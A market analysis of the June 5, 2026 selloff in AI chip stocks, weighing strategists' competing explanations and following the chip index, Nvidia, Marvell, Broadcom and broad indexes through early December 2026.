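Most of the strategists who commented in the week after June 5 called the fall a correction, meaning a drop that takes some of the excess out of prices without ending their rise. Traders also use the word for any fall of at least 10% from a recent high, but the S&P 500 did not fall that far in June. Fewer strategists mainly blamed interest rates or thought investors had begun to doubt the AI boom itself, though many headlines gave the opposite impression.

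### The case for a correction

Ohsung Kwon, the Wells Fargo strategist who called chip shares overbought, told Reuters on June 5 that he did not think it was "the end of the semi bull market", as The Straits Times reported. He was more cautious in a note to clients the following Monday, which Leon (2026) described in *AI Selloff a 'Wake-Up Call' for Investors, Wells Fargo Says*. Kwon still expected investors to return to chip shares, because the big technology companies were raising money to spend on data centers, but he thought the "sugar high" was probably over and the rally would slow down. He advised clients to own AI shares and sell call options, a trade that suits investors who expect prices to rise slowly. Selling the options brings in a fee now but gives up most of the gain if the shares soar.

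Mike Wilson, chief equity strategist at Morgan Stanley, called Friday "a healthy reset" and kept a year-end target of 8,000 for the S&P 500, about 8% above Friday's close. Chris Larkin of E*Trade, a Morgan Stanley brokerage, also thought the market had been due for a reset, but warned that it might now react more strongly to bad news. *The AI trade's worst day in a year became a buying opportunity* (Roytburg, 2026) reports both views and adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors to buy because demand for AI chips kept exceeding supply. Huang's view is weak evidence because his company sells those chips.

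Scott Chronert of Citi raised his year-end target for the S&P 500 to 8,100, according to Terzo (2026), in *BofA Bears*. He expected the companies in the index to earn $350 a share in 2026 and $400 in 2027, with AI driving much of the growth. At JPMorgan, Andrew Tyler lowered his short-term view from "bullish" to "tactically cautious", but was still comfortable buying after falls, according to Herald Business' *JPMorgan*.

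UBS's *Equities fall on tech pressures*, a June 8 note, makes the fullest case for a correction. UBS expected the rally to resume because demand for AI services still exceeded supply and because share sales by big technology companies suggested they would keep spending. It also noted that an equal-weighted version of the S&P 500, in which every company counts the same, fell only 1.4% on June 5.

Several investors described the selling as profit-taking. Alexander Wah of the investment firm Prince Capital had trimmed some holdings before June to take profits, and Chris Versace of TheStreet Pro said profit-taking partly explained the selling, according to Techflie's *Why high-flying chip stocks are suddenly looking vulnerable* (2026). The fund manager Louis Navellier blamed both profit-taking and interest rates. Michael Ball of Bloomberg thought investors were marking down a crowded trade, not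 abandoning it, according to GMT Eight's *U.S. AI Trading Frenzy Collapses as Jobs Data Fuels Fed Hike Fears* (2026).

The Chinese commentator 研外之意 argued in *仓位崩了，故事还在* that if investors had lost faith in AI demand, they should have sold Nvidia first, yet Nvidia fell only about 6% while Marvell and Micron fell far more. This is a good argument against a sudden loss of faith in demand, but a weaker one against the possibility that investors thought chip shares had become too expensive. Marvell and Micron had risen much more than Nvidia that spring, so investors worried about prices would also have sold them first.

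### The case for a rate shock

Ryan Detrick, chief market strategist at the investment firm Carson Group, told Reuters that after nine weeks of gains "the dam just broke". Detrick said the strong jobs report had made it hard for the Fed to cut rates in 2026, and investors were "throwing a fit" by selling the year's big winners. This explains why the fall came on that Friday and hit chip shares hardest. But most traders had stopped expecting cuts well before June 5, and it was the chance of a rate increase that grew that day.

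Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever made a stronger case by looking at a longer period. *The AI rally may have finally met its match in the Fed* (McGeever, 2026) reported that before the Iran war traders had expected nearly three quarter-point rate cuts, and by June 9 they almost fully expected one rise, a swing of about one percentage point and many times larger than the change on June 5. *Mystery NASDAQ selloff adds tension into a make-or-break week* (Choe, 2026) reported that the ten-year Treasury yield had climbed from 3.97% just before the war to 4.54%. In McGeever's view, bubbles usually burst when several indicators become extreme at once, and the cost of money is one of the most powerful.

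Chip shares nearly doubled while much of that swing was taking place, so McGeever's account holds only if investors stop ignoring expected rates once they reach a certain level, and nobody could say in advance what that level was. Economists also disagreed about whether a rate increase would do much harm. Seema Shah of the fund manager Principal warned that policymakers could start considering increases if hiring stayed strong, while Neil Dutta of the research firm Renaissance Macro thought that increases in response to job growth need not be bad for shares.

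### The case for a crack in the AI trade

Dennis Dick of Triple D Trading told Reuters that buying every dip without thinking had made money until June 5 and "that ended today". Dick was describing a trading habit and did not say that demand for AI was weakening. His remark looked right for a few days. By June 11, investors had used each rebound as a chance to sell, according to Invezz's *Wall Street's AI-fueled surge is running into resistance* (2026). But anyone who bought the chip index at its June 5 close was up at least 15% by the end of the month.

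Others came closer to saying the AI trade itself was in trouble. Mark Hackett of Nationwide thought investors were asking whether growth had peaked. Roytburg reported that Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management compared the technology rally to Icarus, with its wings now melting, and took Alphabet's share sale as the first warning. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of the AI investment platform Reflexivity, said the selloff "wasn't random" and listed concentrated ownership, high prices and very high expectations among its causes. *Reality Hits AI Stocks*, a column in the Slovak newspaper Štandard, said most plainly that investors were starting to reassess the assumptions behind the whole rally.

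Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, gave the most prominent warning, telling clients on June 5 to "take profits". Her team tracks 10 signs that have tended to come before a peak in the S&P 500, and seven were present, according to *Bank of America told investors to ‘take profits.’* (Roytburg, 2026). One was the "Rule of 20", under which shares are expensive if the market's price-to-earnings ratio plus the inflation rate exceeds 20. The ratio was above 30 and inflation was above 4%, so the sum was above 34. The others included an extreme gap between the priciest and cheapest shares, a boom in mergers, and stricter lending by banks.

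These signs had been building for months before the rout. Five of the seven had appeared by April, before chip shares made much of their gain. Subramanian's forecast was milder than the coverage suggested. The year-end target of 7,100 for the S&P 500 was 3.8% below Friday's close.

Two investors had published better arguments that the rally was ending a few days before the fall. *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June 3 note by Owen Lamont of the fund manager Acadian. Lamont thought the clearest sign of a bubble was the profit forecasts used to justify share prices. Since 1985, analysts had on average predicted that S&P 500 earnings would grow 13% a year, but they grew about 7%. By June 2026, analysts expected long-term growth of 20.2% a year, more than the 18.6% they expected at the peak in 2000, according to Fortune (2026).

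Over five years, growth of 20.2% a year would multiply profits by 2.5, while growth of 7% would multiply them by only 1.4. The difference matters for much shorter forecasts too. Chronert's target of 8,100 is 20.25 times the $400 a share that Citi expected for 2027. If earnings grew 7% from $350 instead, they would reach $374.50, and the same multiple would give:

374.5 × 20.25 = 7,584

The S&P 500 closed at that level on June 4, the day before the rout. By Lamont's historical average, investors had therefore already paid for all of the next year's growth.

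However, analysts had so far underestimated earnings in this boom, which supported the optimists' view. They had raised their average forecast of 2027 earnings from $352 to $399 a share between January and late June.

The second argument came from Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis. He held options that would gain value if chip shares fell. According to *Dot-Com Bubble Deja Vu* (Suresh, 2026), Burry called memory chips the most reliably cyclical part of the technology industry. Makers compete by producing cheaply, so high prices lead them to build factories until there is a glut. JPMorgan analysts had suggested that long-term supply contracts had ended this cycle. Burry thought the contracts would make the glut worse by giving makers the confidence to build too much.

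Broadcom's deals to secure memory through 2027 are the kind of commitment Burry had in mind. If Burry is right, Micron's thirteenfold rise in earnings is not reassuring, because a memory maker's profits look best just before a glut. But nothing in June showed that a glut had begun. Fortune (2026) reported that Apple raised prices later that month because chips were in short supply.

### How common each view was

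Of 18 people and institutions that gave a verdict between June 5 and June 12, 11 leaned toward calling the fall a correction: Kwon, Wilson, Larkin, Chronert, Tyler, UBS, Wah, Versace, Navellier, Ball and 研外之意. Detrick and McGeever stressed a rate shock, while Hackett, Jacobsen, Sette, Subramanian and Štandard's columnist had deeper doubts about the rally. The count excludes Lamont and Burry, who wrote before the fall, and Dick and Huang.

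Some of these labels are debatable, since Navellier also mentioned rates and McGeever also believed there was a bubble. The sample isn't random, because journalists choose whom to quote. Banks and brokers also earn more when their clients stay invested. Still, Reuters found on June 5 that many investors expected technology shares to keep rising.

Headlines leaned toward an end to the rally. Ma's mentioned a "bloodbath" and worries about the chip boom "petering out", but the only analyst Ma quoted, Christopher Hodge of Natixis, discussed jobs and the Fed. GMT Eight's headline described the AI "trading frenzy" as collapsing, but in the article GMT Eight called the AI bubble unlikely to burst outright. interactive investor's headline was a question, *Has tech sector sell-off called top of the market?*

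### What each view predicted

| View | Company sales | Interest rates | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Strong growth; UBS expected S&P 500 earnings per share to rise 20% in 2026 | No agreed forecast; UBS expected a cut in December | New highs; S&P 500 at 8,000 to 8,100 by year-end (Morgan Stanley, Citi) |
| Rate shock | Little change at first, then slower growth | At least one rise by December | Weak, above all for the year's winners, while expected rates keep climbing |
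| Crack | Growth below forecasts as AI customers spend less | No particular forecast | Few or no lasting new highs; S&P 500 at 7,100 by year-end (Bank of America) |

The optimists were right about sales, at least through Broadcom's September results, and the chip index had passed its June 3 peak by the end of June. UBS was wrong about rates. It had argued that the Fed would raise them only if economic growth picked up, wages rose faster and inflation broke out of its recent range, but the Fed raised them in September even though core inflation had hardly moved.

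Bank of America repeated its target at the end of June, as the S&P 500 finished its best quarter since 2020, according to Fortune (2026). The forecast looked poor then but much better by autumn. Charles Schwab reported that the S&P 500 closed at 6,910 on November 20, partly because of doubts about the financing of AI construction.

New highs in June are consistent with a bubble. In late June, the research firm Capital Economics thought the bubble was close to bursting, but still expected the S&P 500 to end the year at 8,250 and then fall 21%. A forecast like that is hard to disprove for a long time.

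### Comparisons with March 2000 and April 2025

Burry compared the two months ending June 2, 2026, with the two months ending March 10, 2000, when the dot-com bubble peaked. The chip index gained 92% in the recent period and 99% in the earlier one, while the Nasdaq-100 gained 33.4% and 37.3%, respectively. The 92% gain seems to be measured from the March 30 low, which makes the two periods look slightly more alike than they were.

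Between March 2000 and October 2002, the chip index lost more than 80% of its value and the Nasdaq composite lost more than three-quarters. But this is a single case, and Burry picked it because the charts looked alike. Subramanian found another similarity in the gap between the best and worst technology shares, which was the widest since February 2000.

The evidence from valuations was mixed. Bank of America judged the S&P 500 expensive on 17 of 20 measures, eight of which were higher than at the dot-com peak. J.P. Morgan Private Bank compared the chip rally with earlier rushes into popular shares, including the "Nifty Fifty", a group of large American companies that investors favored in the 1960s and early 1970s. Those shares had traded at nearly twice the S&P 500's current price-to-earnings ratio. But many of them fell by half or more in the bear market of 1973–74, so being cheaper than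 they were is little reassurance.

The more encouraging comparison is April 2025, when the Nasdaq composite last had a worse day. The S&P 500 was back at a record by late June. But investors had sold because of tariffs, and in May Trump cut the tariff on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%. No government could remove the causes of the 2026 fall as easily.

### What followed earlier one-day falls in chip shares

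Falls as large as June 5's are too rare to show what usually follows them. McGeever counted only three larger ones since the chip index began in 1994. Chip shares recovered within months of the March 2020 crash, but the Fed had cut its rate almost to zero that month, whereas in June 2026 traders expected a rate increase.

Tom Lee, head of research at Fundstrat, used a lower threshold to get more cases. After a large fund of chip shares fell 7% on June 23, *Semis -7% 1D. This is the 18th time since 2011* (Lee, 2026) examined what had followed 17 earlier falls of 6% or more.

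| Time after the fall | Median gain | Share of cases with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 88% |
| 3 months | 23% | 88% |
| 6 months | 39% | 94% |

Lee concluded that investors should buy. *Here's what happened after 17 other one-day plunges in semiconductor stocks*, by Goldstein, describes Lee as usually bullish, but the figures are still worth considering. The only exceptions in them came in 2024 and early 2025, when investors, Lee argued, knew much less about how much companies would spend on AI.

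Lee's sample of 17 falls almost certainly includes June 5, whose one-month result was not yet known on June 23. That leaves at most 16 complete cases, of which 88% is 14 and 94% is 15. Steep falls also tend to come in clusters, so several of these cases probably belong to the same episode. Lee's sample starts in 2011, so it leaves out the long declines after 2000 and in 2008, when many investors who bought after a bad day went on to lose money. Chip shares rose so much after 2011 that buying on an ordinary day usually made money too.

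The June 5 rout initially followed Lee's typical case, with a full recovery within a month. But on December 2, nearly six months later, the chip index was about 21% below its June 5 close.

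## Chip stocks from June to December 2026

Chip shares made up all of their June 5 loss within two weeks and peaked on June 22. By mid-July, the chip index was below its June 5 close. It partly recovered in late summer, then fell by more than 10% in both October and November. On December 4 it closed about 24% below its June 5 close but was still up 32% for the year.

### The sessions of June 8 and June 9

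Chipmakers as a group rose 5.6% on Monday, June 8, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Rally in AI Trade Revival After Plunge*. This recovered about half of Friday's 10.3% loss, since a full recovery required an 11.5% gain. The broad indexes rose much less, with Choe reporting gains of 0.3% for the S&P 500 and 0.9% for the Nasdaq composite.

Some of the biggest gains followed company news. Marvell rose 9.6% after S&P announced that the company would join the S&P 500 on June 22, so index funds would soon have to buy its shares. Intel rose 11.2% after a press report that Alphabet and Nvidia were considering it as a backup chip supplier, according to the *Stock Market Update* for that day. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Leads as Chip Stocks Bounce* reported that Micron gained 9.9% but Broadcom only 2.8%.

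Seoul's stock market had closed on Friday before trading began in New York. The Kospi fell 8.3% on Monday and rose 8.2% on Tuesday.

Trading in New York was more erratic on Tuesday than on Monday. The Nasdaq composite was down more than 4% around midday but closed about 1% lower. Micron went from a gain of 4.2% to a loss of 7.6% within hours. Marvell was down 13.3% at 1 p.m. and closed about 10% lower, erasing Monday's gain.

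Roytburg wrote that nobody knew exactly what caused the swing, but listed several possible reasons: SpaceX was due to go public that Friday, OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially for their own listings, and new inflation figures were due on Wednesday and Thursday. Higher interest rates are an unlikely cause, because the ten-year Treasury yield slipped from 4.56% to 4.54%, according to Choe. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. A swing this large with so little news is easier to explain if many short-term traders held the same few shares.

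### New records, and the peak of June 22

The chip index had passed its June 3 high by June 18, when it rose 6.42% to a record close, according to Hyerczyk (2026) in *Nasdaq Index Forecast*. Share prices had dropped after the Fed's June meeting ended on June 17, but technology investors reversed the loss within a day.

The index reached its highest close of the year, 14,634.72, on Monday, June 22 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). It had risen 19% in the 10 trading days since its June 5 close, and was about 5% above the June 3 high and 107% above its 2025 close.

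The broad indexes took longer to set new records. The Nasdaq composite ended June at 26,213, up 21.4% for the quarter, its best in six years, according to RTHK (2026), but it was still 3.3% below its June 2 record. It set its next record on September 21, closing at 27,122.09, seven points above the old one. The S&P 500 had set a new record by August 7, perhaps because it depends less on technology companies.

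| Index | Early-June high | New record | Highest close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip index | Just under 14,000 (June 3) | By June 18 | 14,634.72 (June 22) |
| S&P 500 | About 7,600 (June 2) | By August 7 | At least 7,818.93 (October 6) |
| Nasdaq composite | 27,114.90 (June 2) | September 21 | At least 27,599.79 (October 6) |

All three indexes recovered from the June 5 fall, but at different times. When the Nasdaq composite set its new record, chip stocks were already well below their peak.

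### The July fall

The chip index lost 20.6% in July, its worst month since October 2008. By July 17 it was 20% below its June peak, the usual definition of a bear market, according to 鉅亨網's *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25% Sandisk、美光最慘* (2026). It was then at roughly 11,700 points, about 4% below its June 5 close. Investors who bought at that close and held were up 19% by June 22 but had lost the entire gain by July 17.

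Reporters gave reasons for the July fall that were already familiar in early June. Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch. What's next?* (2026) cited high share prices and questions about how long the boom in AI spending could last. At the end of July, 金融界's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026) reported that investors were looking more critically at big technology companies' spending plans and worrying about freely available AI models that were cheaper to run and needed less equipment.

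In July, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls from its lenders as prices fell. No investor had been named as a forced seller in the June 5 rout. The fund had invested heavily in companies tied to the AI boom. One of its past investments was the memory maker SanDisk, whose shares rose 858% in the first half of the year and then lost almost half their value in July.

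On nearly half of July's 22 trading days, the chip index closed up or down by at least 4%. It gained 8.3% over two days at the end of the month but was still 23% below its peak, and all 30 of its stocks were lower than on June 22. Charles Lemonides of the investment firm Valueworks said he would not be surprised by a fairly strong rebound, but he doubted that chip shares would lead the next stage of the bull market.

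### Records without the chip index

The chip index rebounded over the next two months, but only the broad indexes set new records. On August 13 the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,798.99. SanDisk jumped 13.7% and Micron 4.2% that day, after mild producer-price figures eased fears of a September rate rise, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500 notches record-high close as US rate-hike worries ease* (2026).

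In mid-September the leaders of several large AI companies warned about the safety of their technology, which set off a worldwide fall in technology shares. The Fed raised interest rates the same week, but prices soon rebounded. On September 21 the chip index rose 4.3%, Intel gained 12.2%, and AMD's market value reached $1 trillion for the first time. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) attributed the gains to cheaper oil, lower bond yields and signs that AI spending was still growing.

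The chip index ended September at 12,628.62, 3% above its June 5 close but 14% below its June peak. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq composite set records on October 6, even though the ten-year Treasury yield was around 5.28%, three-quarters of a percentage point higher than on June 5. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of UBS warned that fewer companies were driving the gains, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

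### Two months of heavy losses

The chip index fell 15.36% in October, to 10,688.80, and another 11.70% in November, to 9,438.71, for a combined loss of 25.26%. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, calculated that the index had last fallen by more than 10% in consecutive months in the autumn of 2008. During that run, in the global financial crisis, it lost 13.02%, 21.97% and 17.22% in three successive months.

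The cause of the October fall is unclear. Bond yields were very high at the start of the month, but they had already been high when the broad indexes set their records. Most of the losses were in chip shares. On November 4, the S&P 500 was less than 2% below its October 6 record.

The causes of the November falls are better documented, and several had little to do with the worries of early June.

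### The plunge of November 5

On Thursday, November 5, the chip index fell 12.25%, more than on June 5 and the most in a day since March 2020. Ehsan and International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) both give this closing figure, and 정 (2026), in *美 민주당 승리에 AI 규제 우려 확산⋯나스닥 5.5% 급락*, reports a fall of more than 12%. Some reports give the loss as 11.48%, which probably dates from just before the close. Fortune reported at 3:41 p.m. that the day's largest loss so far was 11%, and the selling continued after that.

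| Index | June 5 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip index | −10.3% | −12.25% |
| Nasdaq composite | −4.18% | −5.5% |
| S&P 500 | −2.64% | −4.4% |
| Dow | −1.35% | −3.4% |

The fall was deeper and broader than June's. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 closed lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026), whereas food and health care companies had gained on June 5. The VIX, which measures how much option traders expect the S&P 500 to move, jumped almost 70% to 28.18. Jay Hatfield of Infrastructure Capital Advisors called the fall "a true panic" and blamed it entirely on chip shares and a possible slowdown in the AI trade. The Nasdaq composite closed 12% below its October 6 record.

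Most reporters traced the selling to the midterm elections two days earlier, in which Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Investors feared that Democratic lawmakers and governors would restrict the building of data centers, which would reduce demand for chips however much technology companies wanted to spend. Voters also passed most of the 41 state and local ballot measures on slowing such construction, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

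The timing does not fit this explanation neatly. On Wednesday, with the election results known, the Dow rose 3% and the S&P 500 gained 1.6%. But investors had already begun to sell the companies most exposed to data-center construction. The power producer Vistra fell 14% that day and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13%, while Nvidia lost only 3%. Asian markets then fell overnight, with the Kospi down 5.28%, and weak results from technology companies such as Qualcomm further hurt sentiment. By Thursday's close, Nvidia had lost more than 9%, Micron more than 15% and SanDisk 22%.

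The election was a cause nobody had cited in June. It was a political threat to data center construction, not a sign that customers wanted fewer chips or couldn't pay for them. But in both months, high share prices depended on how long companies would keep building data centers at that pace, and many of the same companies fell furthest.

### Nvidia's troubles in late November

The chip index fell 10.73% to 8,408.59 on November 20, slightly more than it lost on June 5. Charles Schwab linked that day's fall in the S&P 500 partly to doubts about how companies would finance AI construction, one of the worries from early June. The chip index fell even though Nvidia had just reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled.

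Nvidia also had a leadership crisis, and on Monday, November 23, its board unexpectedly reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. The chip index rose 14.03% that day and fell 7.88% on Tuesday, to 8,832.50. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) found only two other cases since 1994 in which the index gained at least 10% one day and lost at least 7% the next. These were in March 2020, during the pandemic crash, and in April 2025, when Trump paused most of the new tariffs.

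The size of Monday's rise suggests that Huang's absence had been depressing chip shares, but one appointment does not obviously justify a 14% increase in the value of a whole industry, especially since Nvidia's competitors might have benefited from its troubles. Investors were trading chip shares as a group, as they had on June 5.

Tuesday's fall had no single clear cause. Analog Devices reported record results but forecast a lower gross margin, and its shares fell 17.37%. Micron fell 11.01%. A report of new American tariffs also worried investors, though nothing connects it to Tuesday's losses. On Wednesday the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% but closed 0.3% lower, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The session of June 9 was similar.

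### The first days of December

Chip shares rallied on December 1, when the index rose 4.7% to 9,883.19. AMD gained 8.4% after the robotaxi company Waymo chose its processors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

On December 2 the chip index fell 2.59% to 9,626.80, leaving it 35.9% above its 2025 close, EconoTimes reported. Nvidia fell more than 3% because members of Congress said Huang's explanations had not convinced them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The next day the index rose 3.9% to 10,002.29. SanDisk gained 12% and AMD 7.1%, while Nvidia fell 0.8%, according to EconoTimes' *Chip Stocks Rise as Crypto-Linked Shares Fall in Split U.S. Session* (2026).

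On Friday, December 4, the index fell 6.40%, to 9,362.48. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target. OpenAI is one of the customers whose chip orders depend on outside money, and slower sales would make that money harder to raise. Nvidia also said it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report with regulators.

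This session resembled June 5 on a smaller scale. Broadcom fell 7.82%, almost exactly as much as in June. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 3.8%, but health care gained 1.6% and consumer staples 1.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). Both days were Fridays on which the Labor Department published its monthly jobs report.

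The June 5 jobs report raised the odds of higher interest rates, while the December 4 report led traders to expect fewer rate rises in 2027. Chip shares fell heavily both times, so such a fall did not require an increase in expected rates.

### December prices compared with June 5

On December 2, the chip index was about 21% below its June 5 close, and on December 4 it was about 24% below. The broad indexes had fallen much less. The table's December 4 levels for the Nasdaq composite and the S&P 500 come from applying that day's percentage falls to the December 3 closes in Xinhua's *纽约股市三大股指3日涨跌不一* (2026).

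| Index | June 5 | November 20 | December 4 | Change from June 5 to December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip index | About 12,250 | 8,408.59 | 9,362.48 | −24% |
| Nasdaq composite | 25,709.43 | 22,617.73 | About 24,186 | −6% |
| S&P 500 | 7,383.74 | 6,910.39 | About 7,297 | −1% |

Six months after the June 5 close, the S&P 500 was roughly unchanged, excluding dividends, while the chip index had fallen by almost a quarter. The chip index would have had to rise 31% to return to its June 5 close and 56% to reach its June 22 record.

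The stocks that fell on June 5 performed very differently in the autumn. Nvidia's and Marvell's June 5 prices below are calculated from their closing prices and gains on June 8. Broadcom's is the estimate based on analysts' price targets. The October 30 prices are worked back from each company's November return.

| Company | June 5 | October 30 | November 30 | Change from June 5 to November 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
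| Marvell | $263.47 | $196 | $144.93 | −45% |
| Nvidia | $205.10 | $205 | $152.55 | −26% |
| Broadcom | About $386 | $326 | $324.30 | −16% |

Marvell, which had fallen furthest on June 5, also lost the most afterward. Its shares were already down a quarter at the end of October, before the election and Nvidia's leadership crisis. That fits the view that its price had risen far more than its profits justified in the spring.

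Nvidia ended October at almost exactly its June 5 price, so its entire loss since the rout came in November, its worst month since April 2022. Broadcom, whose forecast had started the June selling, lost about 16% between June 5 and the end of October but only 0.55% in November.

AMD did much better, at least until the autumn. Its market value rose about 45%, from roughly $690 billion after the June 5 rout, based on the estimate of its loss that day, to $1 trillion on September 21. The stock then fell about 15% on November 5 and 8% on December 4.

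### Which falls repeated the worries of June

Reporters returned to the June worries for some of the later falls and found new causes for others.

| Period | Change in chip index | Main reported causes | Already a worry in early June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | −20.6% | Doubts about AI spending, high prices, forced selling | Yes |
| October | −15.36% | Unclear | Unclear |
| November 5 | −12.25% | Limits on data centers after the midterms | No |
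| November 20 | −10.73% | Doubts about financing AI construction | Yes |
| November 24 | −7.88% | No single cause; followed the rally over Huang | No |
| December 4 | −6.40% | OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's late filing | Partly |

Doubts about AI spending and its financing came up most often. None of these explanations had interest rates as the main cause, even though the Fed raised them in September and the ten-year yield rose from 4.53% on June 5 to 5.08% on December 2. High rates may still have made investors less willing to hold expensive shares, or lenders less willing to finance data centers, without causing a fall on any particular day.

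In June, investors had worried about Broadcom's results and interest rates. Broadcom was due to publish its next quarterly results on December 9, the day the Fed was expected to raise rates again.
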